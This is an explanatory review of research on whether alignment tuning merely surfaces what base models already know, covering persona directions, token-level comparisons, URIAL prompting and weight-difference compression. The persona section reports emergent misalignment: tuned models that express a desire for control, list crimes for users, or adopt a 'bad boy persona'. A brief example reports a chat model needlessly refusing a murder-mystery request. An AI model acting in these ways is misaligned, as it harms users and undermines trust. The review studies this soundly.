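An ordinary assistant is also a persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this persona in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. These averages differed most along a direction that was very similar in all three models. Fantastical characters were at one end and helpful professionals at the other, and each model's normal assistant behavior was close to the professional end.

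Lu and colleagues defined the "Assistant Axis" as the average activation for normal behavior minus the average for the roles. To test whether the axis existed before tuning, they took it from assistant versions of Gemma and Llama and added it to the base models. The base models then completed phrases such as "My job is to" more often as therapists or consultants, and less often with a religious purpose. Base models can sometimes act as assistants from a prompt alone, and this result suggests that they draw on helpful human characters to do so. The assistant seems to begin as a mixture of these characters and to gain other traits, such as being an AI, later.

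Tuning doesn't reliably keep a model in its persona. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to their normal persona when helping with code, but drifted away when the user was distressed or pressed them about their own nature. Prompts that assigned a harmful role got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a role. Preventing the activations from moving too far from the assistant end cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores. The personas in Open Character Training seem more stable, but Maiya and colleagues didn't report testing them in conversations this long.

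### Selecting a persona or changing the model

These results can support the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this reading, the base model already contains many personas, including the assistant and the villain, and tuning selects one. Some of the best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, because a reward is only a number, while fine-tuning examples might describe a villain in detail. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, it also became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The reward didn't contain that character, so the details very probably came from the model.

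Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched for the source of emergent misalignment in pretraining text. In four open models, tuning on harmful data strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Adding individual features to well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This makes it more likely that the misalignment originates in pretraining, but proving it would require pretraining a model without such stories.

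A competing explanation is that narrow tuning wears away a model's safety training. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they trained on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. Lost safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw equally strong effects in a version of GPT-4o that had never had any.

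The tuning data also affects which persona appears. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions from the model's activations before the narrow tuning, which leaves at least half unexplained. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Tuning therefore seems to strengthen and combine tendencies the model already has, rather than select from a fixed set of personas.

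Even if the whole persona came from pretraining, the change isn't superficial for the user. For example, a user who asks how to make money gets a list of crimes instead of freelance jobs. Zhou and colleagues described alignment as learning which formats to use, but a willingness to harm people isn't a format. The persona results are therefore compatible with the knowledge claim but count against the style claim, unless "style" includes values and conduct. They also support the small-data claim, since a few thousand bad examples can undo much of a developer's earlier work.

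Good examples can reverse the damage even faster. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and gave it 35 updates of four secure-code examples each. Misalignment fell to 0.1%. The same number of updates on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although that data contained no code. This quick recovery suggests that the original assistant persona was still largely intact. But some misaligned behaviors in a broader test hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 updates, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

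## Comparing base and tuned models token by token

Most of the studies so far judged models by their finished answers. Researchers can also compare the predictions of a base model and its tuned version at every token. If tuning mainly teaches style, the predictions should differ on greetings and phrasing but not on facts.

### Where the base model ranks each token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model answer a question by always taking its most probable next token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and recorded where it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. A position is *unshifted* if the base model ranks that token first, *marginal* if second or third, and *shifted* if lower. They call the difference between the two models' predictions *token distribution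 shift*.

Suppose a tuned model answers a question with "Great question! The capital of France is Paris." With made-up ranks, the classification might look like this:

| Token | Base model's rank | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 45 | Shifted |
| question | 1 | Unshifted |
| ! | 2 | Marginal |
| Each of the seven tokens in "The capital of France is Paris." | 1 | Unshifted |

Eight of the ten tokens are unshifted, one is marginal and one is shifted. The base model would rarely have opened with "Great", but given that friendly opening, it would produce almost all of the rest on its own.

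In one answer, a Llama 2 chat model called Superman's creators "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", the tuned model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model ranked "writers" first, at 58%, and "artists" third, at 13%. The position is therefore marginal, although either word would have been correct.

### Mostly openings, connecting words and refusals

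Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were "unshifted", meaning the base model also ranked them first, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. They also compared Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version. They reported that 5% to 7% of tokens across the three pairs were "shifted", or outside the base model's top three, although the 92.2% figure implies nearly 8% for the first pair.

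The shifted tokens were often stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or began a refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer these included "Chihuahua" and details of the dog's weight and length. The models disagreed most at the start of a response. After about five tokens, the base model's average rank for the chosen token was below 5. Changes from safety tuning are generally concentrated in the first tokens of a response.

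Lin and colleagues see this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their best evidence that the model's knowledge comes from pretraining is that the base model could write the answer after an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", which contains no relevant facts. They then built URIAL, a prompt that gets a base model to act as an assistant without tuning.

The percentages are harder to interpret because many tokens are easy to predict. The tokenizer splits "Siegel", the name of one of Superman's creators, into "Sie" and "gel", and almost any language model can predict the second piece from the first. Grammar makes many other tokens predictable. Two unrelated base models would probably agree on a large share of tokens too, and without that comparison it's hard to know whether 77.7% is high.

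The models' prompts also differed. The chat model got its official template, with instructions to be respectful and avoid harmful content, while the base model got a plain question-and-answer layout. Some of the shifts towards polite phrases and refusals may therefore come from the instructions rather than the tuning.

Ranks also ignore how confident a model is. If tuning raises the probability of the top token from 40% to 99%, the position still counts as unshifted. Such changes are common, according to Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They measured a model's *branching factor*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens it has at each step:

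branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

The branching factor is 4 when four options are equally likely and 1 when a single option is certain. Tuning typically reduced it by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A rank comparison can miss much of this narrowing.

### The base model reads the tuned model's answer

The main weakness of the method is that the base model always predicts each token from the tuned model's text. In a 200-token answer, about 45 tokens (22.3%) are not the base model's first choice. By itself, the base model would have departed from the answer at the first of these and might never have returned to it. The test supplies the tuned model's preceding tokens at every step, so a few early choices may account for most of the difference between the two models' answers.

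A single token can also decide whether an answer is true. Lin and colleagues asked the tuned Mistral model whether Facebook had changed its name, and it replied, "No, Facebook corporation did not change its name." The base model, with their prompt, correctly answered that the company had become Meta. After the word "No", the rest of the false answer is easy to predict, so the rank test would very likely class most of its tokens as unshifted.

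The shifts may also fade later in a response partly because the earlier text leaves both models fewer plausible next tokens, which makes them more likely to agree. Yang and colleagues found that the number of plausible next tokens, called the branching factor, usually falls as a response gets longer in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When they replaced the start of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again.

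A small shift in token distributions doesn't show that a model learned no facts. Most tokens in a specialist answer are ordinary words, so a model can learn many new facts while most of its predictions stay the same. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the same test after continued pretraining meant to add knowledge of specific fields, and reports minimal disruption to the token distributions along with effective learning of the new knowledge.

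### Letting a small tuned model choose a few words

If early and stylistic tokens matter so much, supplying only those tokens should make a base model behave like a tuned one. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) tested this in *Nudging*. They first repeated the rank comparison and found that base models are usually uncertain where tuning changes the token. The base model's top choice had a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but those positions included over 80% of the shifted ones.

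They then let a large base model write, and a much smaller tuned model supplied the next word whenever the base model's top probability fell below a fixed threshold. This affected about 10% of tokens. In one example, Llama 2 70B first answered a school math problem directly and got it wrong. When the small model added "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model worked through the steps and reached the right answer.

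The table gives GSM8K scores for Llama 2 70B and 7B, and for Gemma 2 27B and 2B.

| Model | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Small tuned model | 25.5% | 63.8% |
| Large base model with words from the small tuned model | 46.2% | 74.6% |
| Large tuned model | 48.5% | 85.4% |

The Llama result is good evidence of elicitation. The combination scored far above either model alone and nearly matched the large tuned model, so much of the mathematical ability must have come from the base model. The Gemma result is less clear, because the small tuned model was already good at math and the combination was still 11 points behind the large tuned model. In both cases, the small model supplied the word wherever the base model was uncertain, and some of those words may have been numbers or reasoning steps rather than style.

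### Swapping tokens after reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues compared chat models. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar analysis to reasoning models and gives a better idea of how much a few tokens can matter. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, one using SimpleRL and the other using DAPO, which lets the model move further from its starting point.

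They measured the difference between the full sets of next-token probabilities rather than ranks. For the base model's distribution P and the trained model's distribution Q, with M as the average of the two, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is:

JS = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) is the sum, over all tokens, of P × log(P/M). JS is zero when the models agree exactly and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the base model gives them 60% and 40% and the trained model gives them 40% and 60%, JS is 0.02. If one model gives them 90% and 10% and the other the reverse, JS is 0.37. The researchers usually treated values above 0.1 as high.

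On responses to the AIME 2024 math problems, the divergence was close to zero at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL and over 83% for DAPO. It was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end. To test whether the few large differences mattered, Meng and colleagues had the base model write solutions but took the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence passed a set threshold. They also did the reverse, putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions.

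The table shows roughly how many token swaps per response it took to gain or lose the benefit of training. It leaves out swaps where both models chose the same token.

| Main writer and source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with SimpleRL tokens | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL model, with base tokens | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
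| Base model, with DAPO tokens | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| DAPO model, with base tokens | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

Changing only 13 tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's 12.7%. In a control with DAPO, swapping tokens at random positions barely improved accuracy, so the choice of positions was essential. The base model's tokens usually looked reasonable in context but still led to wrong solutions.

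This is much stronger evidence than a count of shifted tokens, because the researchers changed the tokens and measured the effect. But the base model had more help than 38 hints. The procedure consulted the trained model at every position to decide where to intervene, so it used far more of what that model had learned than the 3.9% suggests. Where it didn't intervene, the two models had similar predictions anyway. It's surprising how few swaps were needed for accuracy to recover, but not that it recovered, since enough swaps make the mixture close to the trained model by design.

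Reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that the base model already considered plausible. At positions with high divergence, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a base model can often solve the same problems given enough attempts. Even with DAPO, only about 5% of these choices had a probability below 1% in the base model, though Meng and colleagues think these rare cases may still matter.

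Supervised fine-tuning can change many more tokens. Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 reasoning traces, and its predictions diverged from the base model's more widely and throughout the response. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports 390 shifted tokens on a reasoning question after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 14 in an example from a model trained with reinforcement learning. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, while fine-tuning on traces trains it to copy another model's writing. Lin and colleagues' low percentages for fine-tuned chat models therefore don't apply to fine-tuning in general.

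### How a few tokens can make a large difference

Lin and colleagues count a position as shifted only if the chosen token is outside the base model's top three. Most of the positions where reinforcement learning made a large difference don't meet this definition. At about 30% of them, the chosen token was already the base model's most likely token, and only its probability had changed.

A made-up example shows how such changes compound. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and depends on 20 decisions, all of which must be right. If the base model picks the right token 85% of the time at each decision, it solves the problem about 4% of the time (0.85^20). If training raises the 85% to 99%, it succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Only 2% of the predictions have changed. Because the right token was the base model's first choice throughout, the rank test would class every position in a correct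 solution as unshifted.

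## Assistant behaviour without instruction examples

Token comparisons suggest that tuning changes only a few of a base model's predictions. If so, researchers may be able to turn a base model into an assistant without training it on pairs of requests and answers. They have tried prompts, training on answers alone, training on a single unrelated task, and a few hand-written rules. Most of these methods worked surprisingly well on base models from 2023 and 2024, but the resulting assistants were usually worse or less dependable than instruction-tuned ones.

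### URIAL: three examples in a prompt

After their token comparison, Lin and colleagues built URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt that goes before every user's question and does not change the model's weights. It starts with instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, which they adapted from Llama 2's chat version. Three questions with sample answers follow. The questions ask for common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money.

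The researchers wrote the answers to resemble ChatGPT's. The two ordinary answers open with a greeting and an introduction to the topic, followed by a numbered list with a label and details for each item, and close with a summary and an offer of more help. The answer about torture is a refusal that includes sympathy for the user and a suggestion to report the theft.

"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" tested URIAL on 1,000 prompts from existing datasets. GPT-4 gave the answers to 800 ordinary prompts scores from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to 200 harmful prompts.

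| Model | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factual accuracy | Depth | Engagement | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.36 | 4.87 | 4.29 | 3.89 | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Mistral 7B base, with URIAL | 4.57 | 4.89 | 4.50 | 4.18 | 4.74 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| Llama 2 70B base, with URIAL | 4.72 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.30 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
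| Llama 2 70B base, plain template | 3.70 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 3.19 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 3.33 |

With URIAL, the Mistral and Llama 70B base models scored slightly higher than their tuned versions. For the weaker Llama 2 7B, the tuned version scored higher, 4.47 to 4.33. When people compared answers to 100 of the prompts, they rated 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama 70B pairs as ties. URIAL won more of the remaining pairs, but with so few prompts its lead could be due to chance.

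Llama 2 70B scored 4.88 for safety when the prompt contained the instructions and only the renewable energy example, compared with 1.50 with the plain template. The prompt no longer contained an example of a refusal, so the model must already have been able to refuse.

Some of GPT-4's ratings were generous. When someone asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery, Llama 2 70B Chat refused, on the grounds that murder mysteries might cause harm. The base model with URIAL gave ten ideas, but in each of the last five, the killer turns out to be someone previously considered something else, such as a victim or a witness. GPT-4 gave this answer 5 out of 5 for depth.

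Lin and colleagues also tried choosing examples by relevance, retrieving the most similar questions from a pool of 800,000 for each prompt. Llama 2 7B averaged 3.72 with these examples and 4.33 with URIAL. They conclude that well-written examples work better than relevant ones. But most of the gap comes from safety, which URIAL's instructions and torture example address. On the other five qualities, the model averaged 4.03 with the retrieved examples and 4.34 with URIAL.

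### Where prompting falls short of tuning

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on a harder benchmark, MT-Bench. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, base with URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
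|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version only on first answers, and only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, the two models on which Lin and colleagues had reported success. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the tuned model's first-answer score rose by 1.6 points and the prompted base model's by 0.1. The scores don't show whether the newer tuning added more or the base model improved in ways that three examples can't bring out.

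URIAL's examples contain only one exchange each, which partly explains the large gap on follow-ups. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-exchange examples brought it to 6.71 at best, still a point below the tuned model. LIMA had a similar weakness in conversation until its developers added 30 dialogues.

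First-answer scores stopped improving at about 10 to 30 examples, even though Llama 3.1 8B could fit more than 200 in its context window. Choosing the examples carefully was more effective than adding more. The researchers tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-answer score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.81. But they had also used MT-Bench to select the examples, and the gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 were less consistent.

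They then compared prompting and tuning on the same examples, each a single exchange. With Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods scored almost the same on first answers with up to 50 examples, and tuning scored higher with more. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best score. But the small tuning runs may have been too short, since 30 examples gave only about two dozen weight updates at a low learning rate.

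Zhao and colleagues found that models answered follow-up questions better when tuned on more examples, but worse when given more examples in the prompt. With enough examples in the prompt, the answers were worse than those of the base model with none. None of the data contained a follow-up question, so the tuned models had learned something more general. The researchers suggest that the prompted models were copying the style of the examples too closely.

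Prompted models also depend more than tuned models on how the software picks each token, which the *temperature* setting controls. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, while higher values let in less probable ones. At temperature zero, with a penalty for repeating tokens, the Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Without examples, its score depended heavily on the temperature. With URIAL, it varied much less, although quality still dropped at a temperature of 1 with no limit on unlikely tokens. The tuned model did well at every setting tested.

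A base model can look like a competent assistant under one sampling setting and be unreliable under another. Suppose it gives a helpful opening a probability of 40% and each of three useless openings 20%. At temperature zero it always chooses the helpful opening, but with ordinary sampling it starts with a useless one 60% of the time. A tuned model that gives the helpful opening a probability of 99% nearly always starts well under both settings.

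### How closely a prompted base model can imitate a tuned one

High ratings don't show that a prompted base model gives the same answers as its tuned version. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the answers directly, using Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and their tuned versions on 434 disputed yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA. After removing common words and word endings, they measured:

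similarity = words that appear in both answers / words that appear in either answer

Two answers with 100 different words each, 40 of them shared, have a similarity of 40/160, or 0.25.

Lake and colleagues first examined the common finding that tuning makes a model's answers less diverse. On the disputed questions, five answers from Llama 2's base model had an average similarity of 0.17, while five from the chat model had 0.36. But the chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long, and many more of them presented both sides. If a base model answers "yes" three times and "no" twice, and the chat model explains both views every time, the chat model's answers are more alike but each one contains more. They also looked for information that appeared only in the base model's answers, and found that it came mostly from unhelpful answers.

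This suggests that tuning removed little useful information, at least as judged by GPT-4 on questions with several valid answers. The result is less reassuring for creative writing, where someone who asks for five different stories can't get them all from one long answer.

Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model reproduce the chat model's answers, taking the closest of five attempts at each question. On the disputed questions, the average similarity was 0.11 with no examples, 0.24 with URIAL and 0.27 with the chat model's answers to similar questions as examples. The similarity rose to 0.31 when the prompt included a summary of the chat model's answer to the *same* question. On the open-ended questions, including the summary gave 0.33, almost equal to the chat model's similarity to itself (0.34).

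The similarity scores do not fully support the paper's conclusion that prompting can recover the behavior of tuned models, because the summary tells the base model what to write and the comparison uses the base model's best attempt but the chat model's average. On the disputed questions, the base model's average attempt scored 0.25 even with the summary, compared with 0.36 for the chat model.

The quality ratings are better evidence. With examples from similar questions and no summary, the base model received a helpfulness rating of 4.74 out of 5 from GPT-4 on the open-ended questions, against 4.94 for the chat model, and scored slightly higher than the chat model on factual accuracy. The base model could therefore give answers of similar quality by itself, though not necessarily the same answers.

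### Training on responses alone

Zhao and colleagues also kept only the answers in URIAL's examples, removing the questions. The scores hardly changed, falling from 6.99 to 6.94 for Mistral and from 6.95 to 6.83 for Llama 3.1 8B. With only the questions, both models scored lower than with no examples.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that base models also learn to follow instructions when fine-tuned on responses alone. They trained Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on LIMA's responses with the requests left blank, then compared each with the same base model trained on both requests and responses. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, where 50% means equal quality, the response-only Llama won 43.3% of the time against the version trained on both, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

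This is surprising because the training never showed the models that a response should relate to a request. Some of LIMA's responses restate the question, which might have taught the models this connection, but GPT-4 found this in only 99 of 1,030 responses, and rewriting those barely changed OLMo's win rate. Llama 2's developers may also have put instruction data into its pretraining, but OLMo's developers didn't intentionally include any.

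The connection between requests and responses must therefore come from pretraining. To check this, Hewitt and colleagues gave each model a request and compared the probabilities it assigned to the matching response and to a response written for a different request. Llama's base model gave the matching response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time.

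A base model can rank good responses above bad ones and still be unlikely to write either. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, it gives another recipe request a probability of one in a thousand, the tiramisu recipe one in a million, and an unrelated answer one in a billion. It is then much more likely to write the other request than either answer. If training makes everything that looks like an answer 100,000 times more probable, the recipe becomes the most likely of the three, even if the training didn't involve tiramisu.

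### Training on one narrow task

The responses in LIMA at least resemble what an assistant should write. Hewitt and colleagues next trained models on responses that would be wrong for almost any other request, and compared these models with the LIMA-tuned ones as before.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B win rate | OLMo 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
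| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School math problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems usually gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions, rather than verse. Some models' answers kept traces of their training data. When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe model explained the names in a list with a hyphen before each item, as in a list of ingredients. The math model often ended unrelated answers with the marker and number that close its training solutions. Only the chess model failed completely, replying to nearly everything with a game of chess. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games start in the same few ways.

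These models still lost most of their comparisons, so the narrow data was a poor substitute for LIMA's. But the results matter to developers who tune a model for one job and assume it will do nothing else. Hewitt and colleagues advise giving such a model the same safety tests as a general-purpose chatbot.

### Three hand-written rules

Counting changed tokens, as Lin and colleagues did, doesn't show whether the changes are simple. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet knowing which of the other moves to change could require great skill. To find out how simple the changes could be, they replaced training with three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities at every step:

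new probability of a token = base probability × e^score / total for all tokens

1. The score for ending the response rises steadily with length, by 15 points over 250 tokens.
2. Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. For example, "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, because base models often used such words to refuse for no good reason. List markers, line breaks and exclamation marks get +1.
3. Every token already in the response gets −1.5.

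Suppose the base model starts with "I" 60% of the time, "The" 30% and "Sure" 10%. A score of −5 multiplies the probability of "I" by 0.0067. After rescaling, "I" has a probability of 1%, "The" 74% and "Sure" 25%.

With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of its comparisons with the LIMA-tuned version, about as many as the best single-task model. This is surprising because the rules do not depend on the request and contain no facts. Removing the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing the third lowered it to 14.3%.

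The answers were coherent but often not very good. Hewitt and colleagues print three and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. They had adjusted the rules by hand on 56 separate prompts, so some human judgment about good answers went into the scores.

Part of the improvement may come from reducing repetition. Base models easily get stuck repeating themselves when the software always picks the most probable token, as it did here. The third rule discourages this, much like the repetition penalty Zhao and colleagues used when their Mistral base model did well without examples. The plain base model's 2.4% may therefore understate how often it could have given a reasonable answer.

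## What fine-tuning changes in the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike Hewitt and colleagues' three rules, which changed a base model's answers without altering its weights. Researchers can measure the change with the *weight difference*, which is the tuned model's weights minus the base model's. It is often small or easy to compress, which some researchers take as evidence that tuning teaches a model little.

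### Three ways for a difference to be small

A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. The difference between the matrix before and after tuning is *sparse* if tuning changed only a few of them. It has low *rank* if it is the product of two narrow matrices, as in LoRA, where at rank 8 just 65,536 numbers determine every entry. The difference may also need only a few *bits* per entry, such as one bit to record whether the weight went up or down.

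The difference between a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning can be small in one way and large in another. If tuning changes only the diagonal entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 99.98% of the weights stay the same, but the difference has the highest possible rank, 4,096. If tuning adds 0.001 to every entry, every weight changes, but the difference has rank 1.

### DARE: dropping most of the difference

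Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, tested how much of the difference a tuned model needs. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets a random share p of the entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. The expected value of each entry stays the same:

expected value = p × 0 + (1 − p) × entry / (1 − p) = entry

Suppose a layer adds up four inputs, all equal to 1, and tuning changed their weights by 4, −2, 3 and 1 (in units of 0.0001). The tuned output is 6 units above the base model's. With p = 0.5, DARE drops each change half the time and doubles it otherwise. If it drops the second and fourth, the output differs from the base model's by 2 × (4 + 3) = 14 units, and if it drops the first and third, by 2 × (−2 + 1) = −2. These two outcomes are equally likely and average 6, as does every other pair in which one outcome keeps the changes the other drops.

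A single draw can still be far off, though real layers add up thousands of terms, so the errors partly cancel, and the pretrained weights supply most of the output. The typical error grows in proportion to the size of the changes and with √(p / (1 − p)), which is 1 at p = 0.5, 3 at 0.9 and about 10 at 0.99.

Yu and colleagues applied DARE, which randomly drops some of the weight changes made by fine-tuning and rescales the rest, to Llama-family models tuned for chat, math and code. Dropping 90% of the changes barely lowered the models' scores. At 99%, the 70-billion-parameter WizardMath still did well on the school math problems in GSM8K, while the 7B and 13B versions failed. The rescaling was essential. With 90% of the changes dropped, WizardMath 7B's internal activations kept a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.95 with rescaling, but only about 0.68 without it. Keeping the largest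 changes instead of random ones usually worked worse.

DARE fails when the differences are large. The coding model WizardCoder 13B came from Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Most of WizardCoder's weights differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Dropping just 10% of the differences from Llama 2 reduced WizardCoder's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.4% to zero. Newer models may also tolerate less dropping. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) got its best results with DARE at a drop rate of 30% when merging tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B.

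Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning unlocks abilities rather than introducing them. Code Llama's extra pretraining moved the weights much further than fine-tuning did, which fits this view. But DARE shows only that the weight differences are redundant, meaning that many of them have overlapping effects, and they could still store something new. A better test would be to apply DARE to a model tuned on facts its base model lacked, such as Raghavendra and colleagues' news events, and check whether the model still recalls them.

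Why DARE works is also in dispute. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that random dropping is sufficient but not necessary. On this account, only the product of each weight change and the loss gradient has to be random, presumably so that the effects on the loss cancel out.

### BitDelta: one bit per weight

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept every entry of the difference but stored only its sign. Each matrix also gets one scale α, the average size of its entries:

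compressed difference = α × sign(difference)

In the earlier example, the changes 4, −2, 3 and 1 have an average size of 2.5. BitDelta replaces them with 2.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which add up to 5 instead of 6. The researchers then adjust the scales so that the compressed model's predictions match the tuned model's on 800 short passages of web text. The signs stay fixed, so this step trains only one number per matrix.

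BitDelta compares its method of compressing the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights with a low-rank approximation of that difference. At rank 128, the two compressed versions take up the same amount of memory.

| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 39.0 | 13.6 | not tested |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Base plus one-bit difference | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
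| Base plus rank-128 difference | 43.3 | 11.8 | 5.85 |
| Base plus rank-16 difference | 42.4 | 5.1 | 4.99 |

The one-bit version recovered most of the effect of tuning, and the low-rank versions did clearly worse. The adjustment step lowered the rank-128 version's GSM8K score, which had been 17.8. BitDelta also worked on Llama 2 70B Chat, which scored 7.12 on MT-Bench before compression and 7.06 after. The full weight difference from ordinary fine-tuning therefore needs little precision, but it has a fairly high rank.

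BitDelta's scales matter even though there are few of them. When asked for a casual slogan of fewer than ten words, one compressed model wrote a long, formal sentence. After BitDelta adjusted the scales but kept the signs the same, the model wrote a catchy slogan only slightly over the limit. How well it followed the instruction therefore depended on how strongly BitDelta applied the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. Even at one bit per weight, the difference across several billion weights can hold a great deal of information.

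### How much LoRA can learn

Full fine-tuning produces a high-rank weight difference, but a high rank may not be necessary. LoRA trains a low-rank update from the start, whereas compressing a finished difference discards the part that a low-rank matrix can't represent.

A small LoRA has far fewer parameters than the full model, but it could plausibly store much more than style. In Llama 2 7B, rank-8 matrices on every linear layer have about 20 million trained parameters, which take up 40 megabytes at 16 bits each. The text of LIMA's 1,000 examples takes up about 3 megabytes, which leaves a wide margin even though training doesn't use the space perfectly. LoRA can still do worse than full fine-tuning on larger datasets. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which it did significantly worse on math and programming.

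Reinforcement learning seems to need fewer trained parameters. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the report *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) as finding that even rank 1 can match full training in reinforcement learning. At rank 1, our example matrix needs only 8,192 trained parameters, or 0.05% of its entries. Morris and colleagues (2026) also reported reasoning gains from training very few parameters. A likely explanation is that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, while a worked solution gives the model hundreds or thousands of tokens to copy.

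### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

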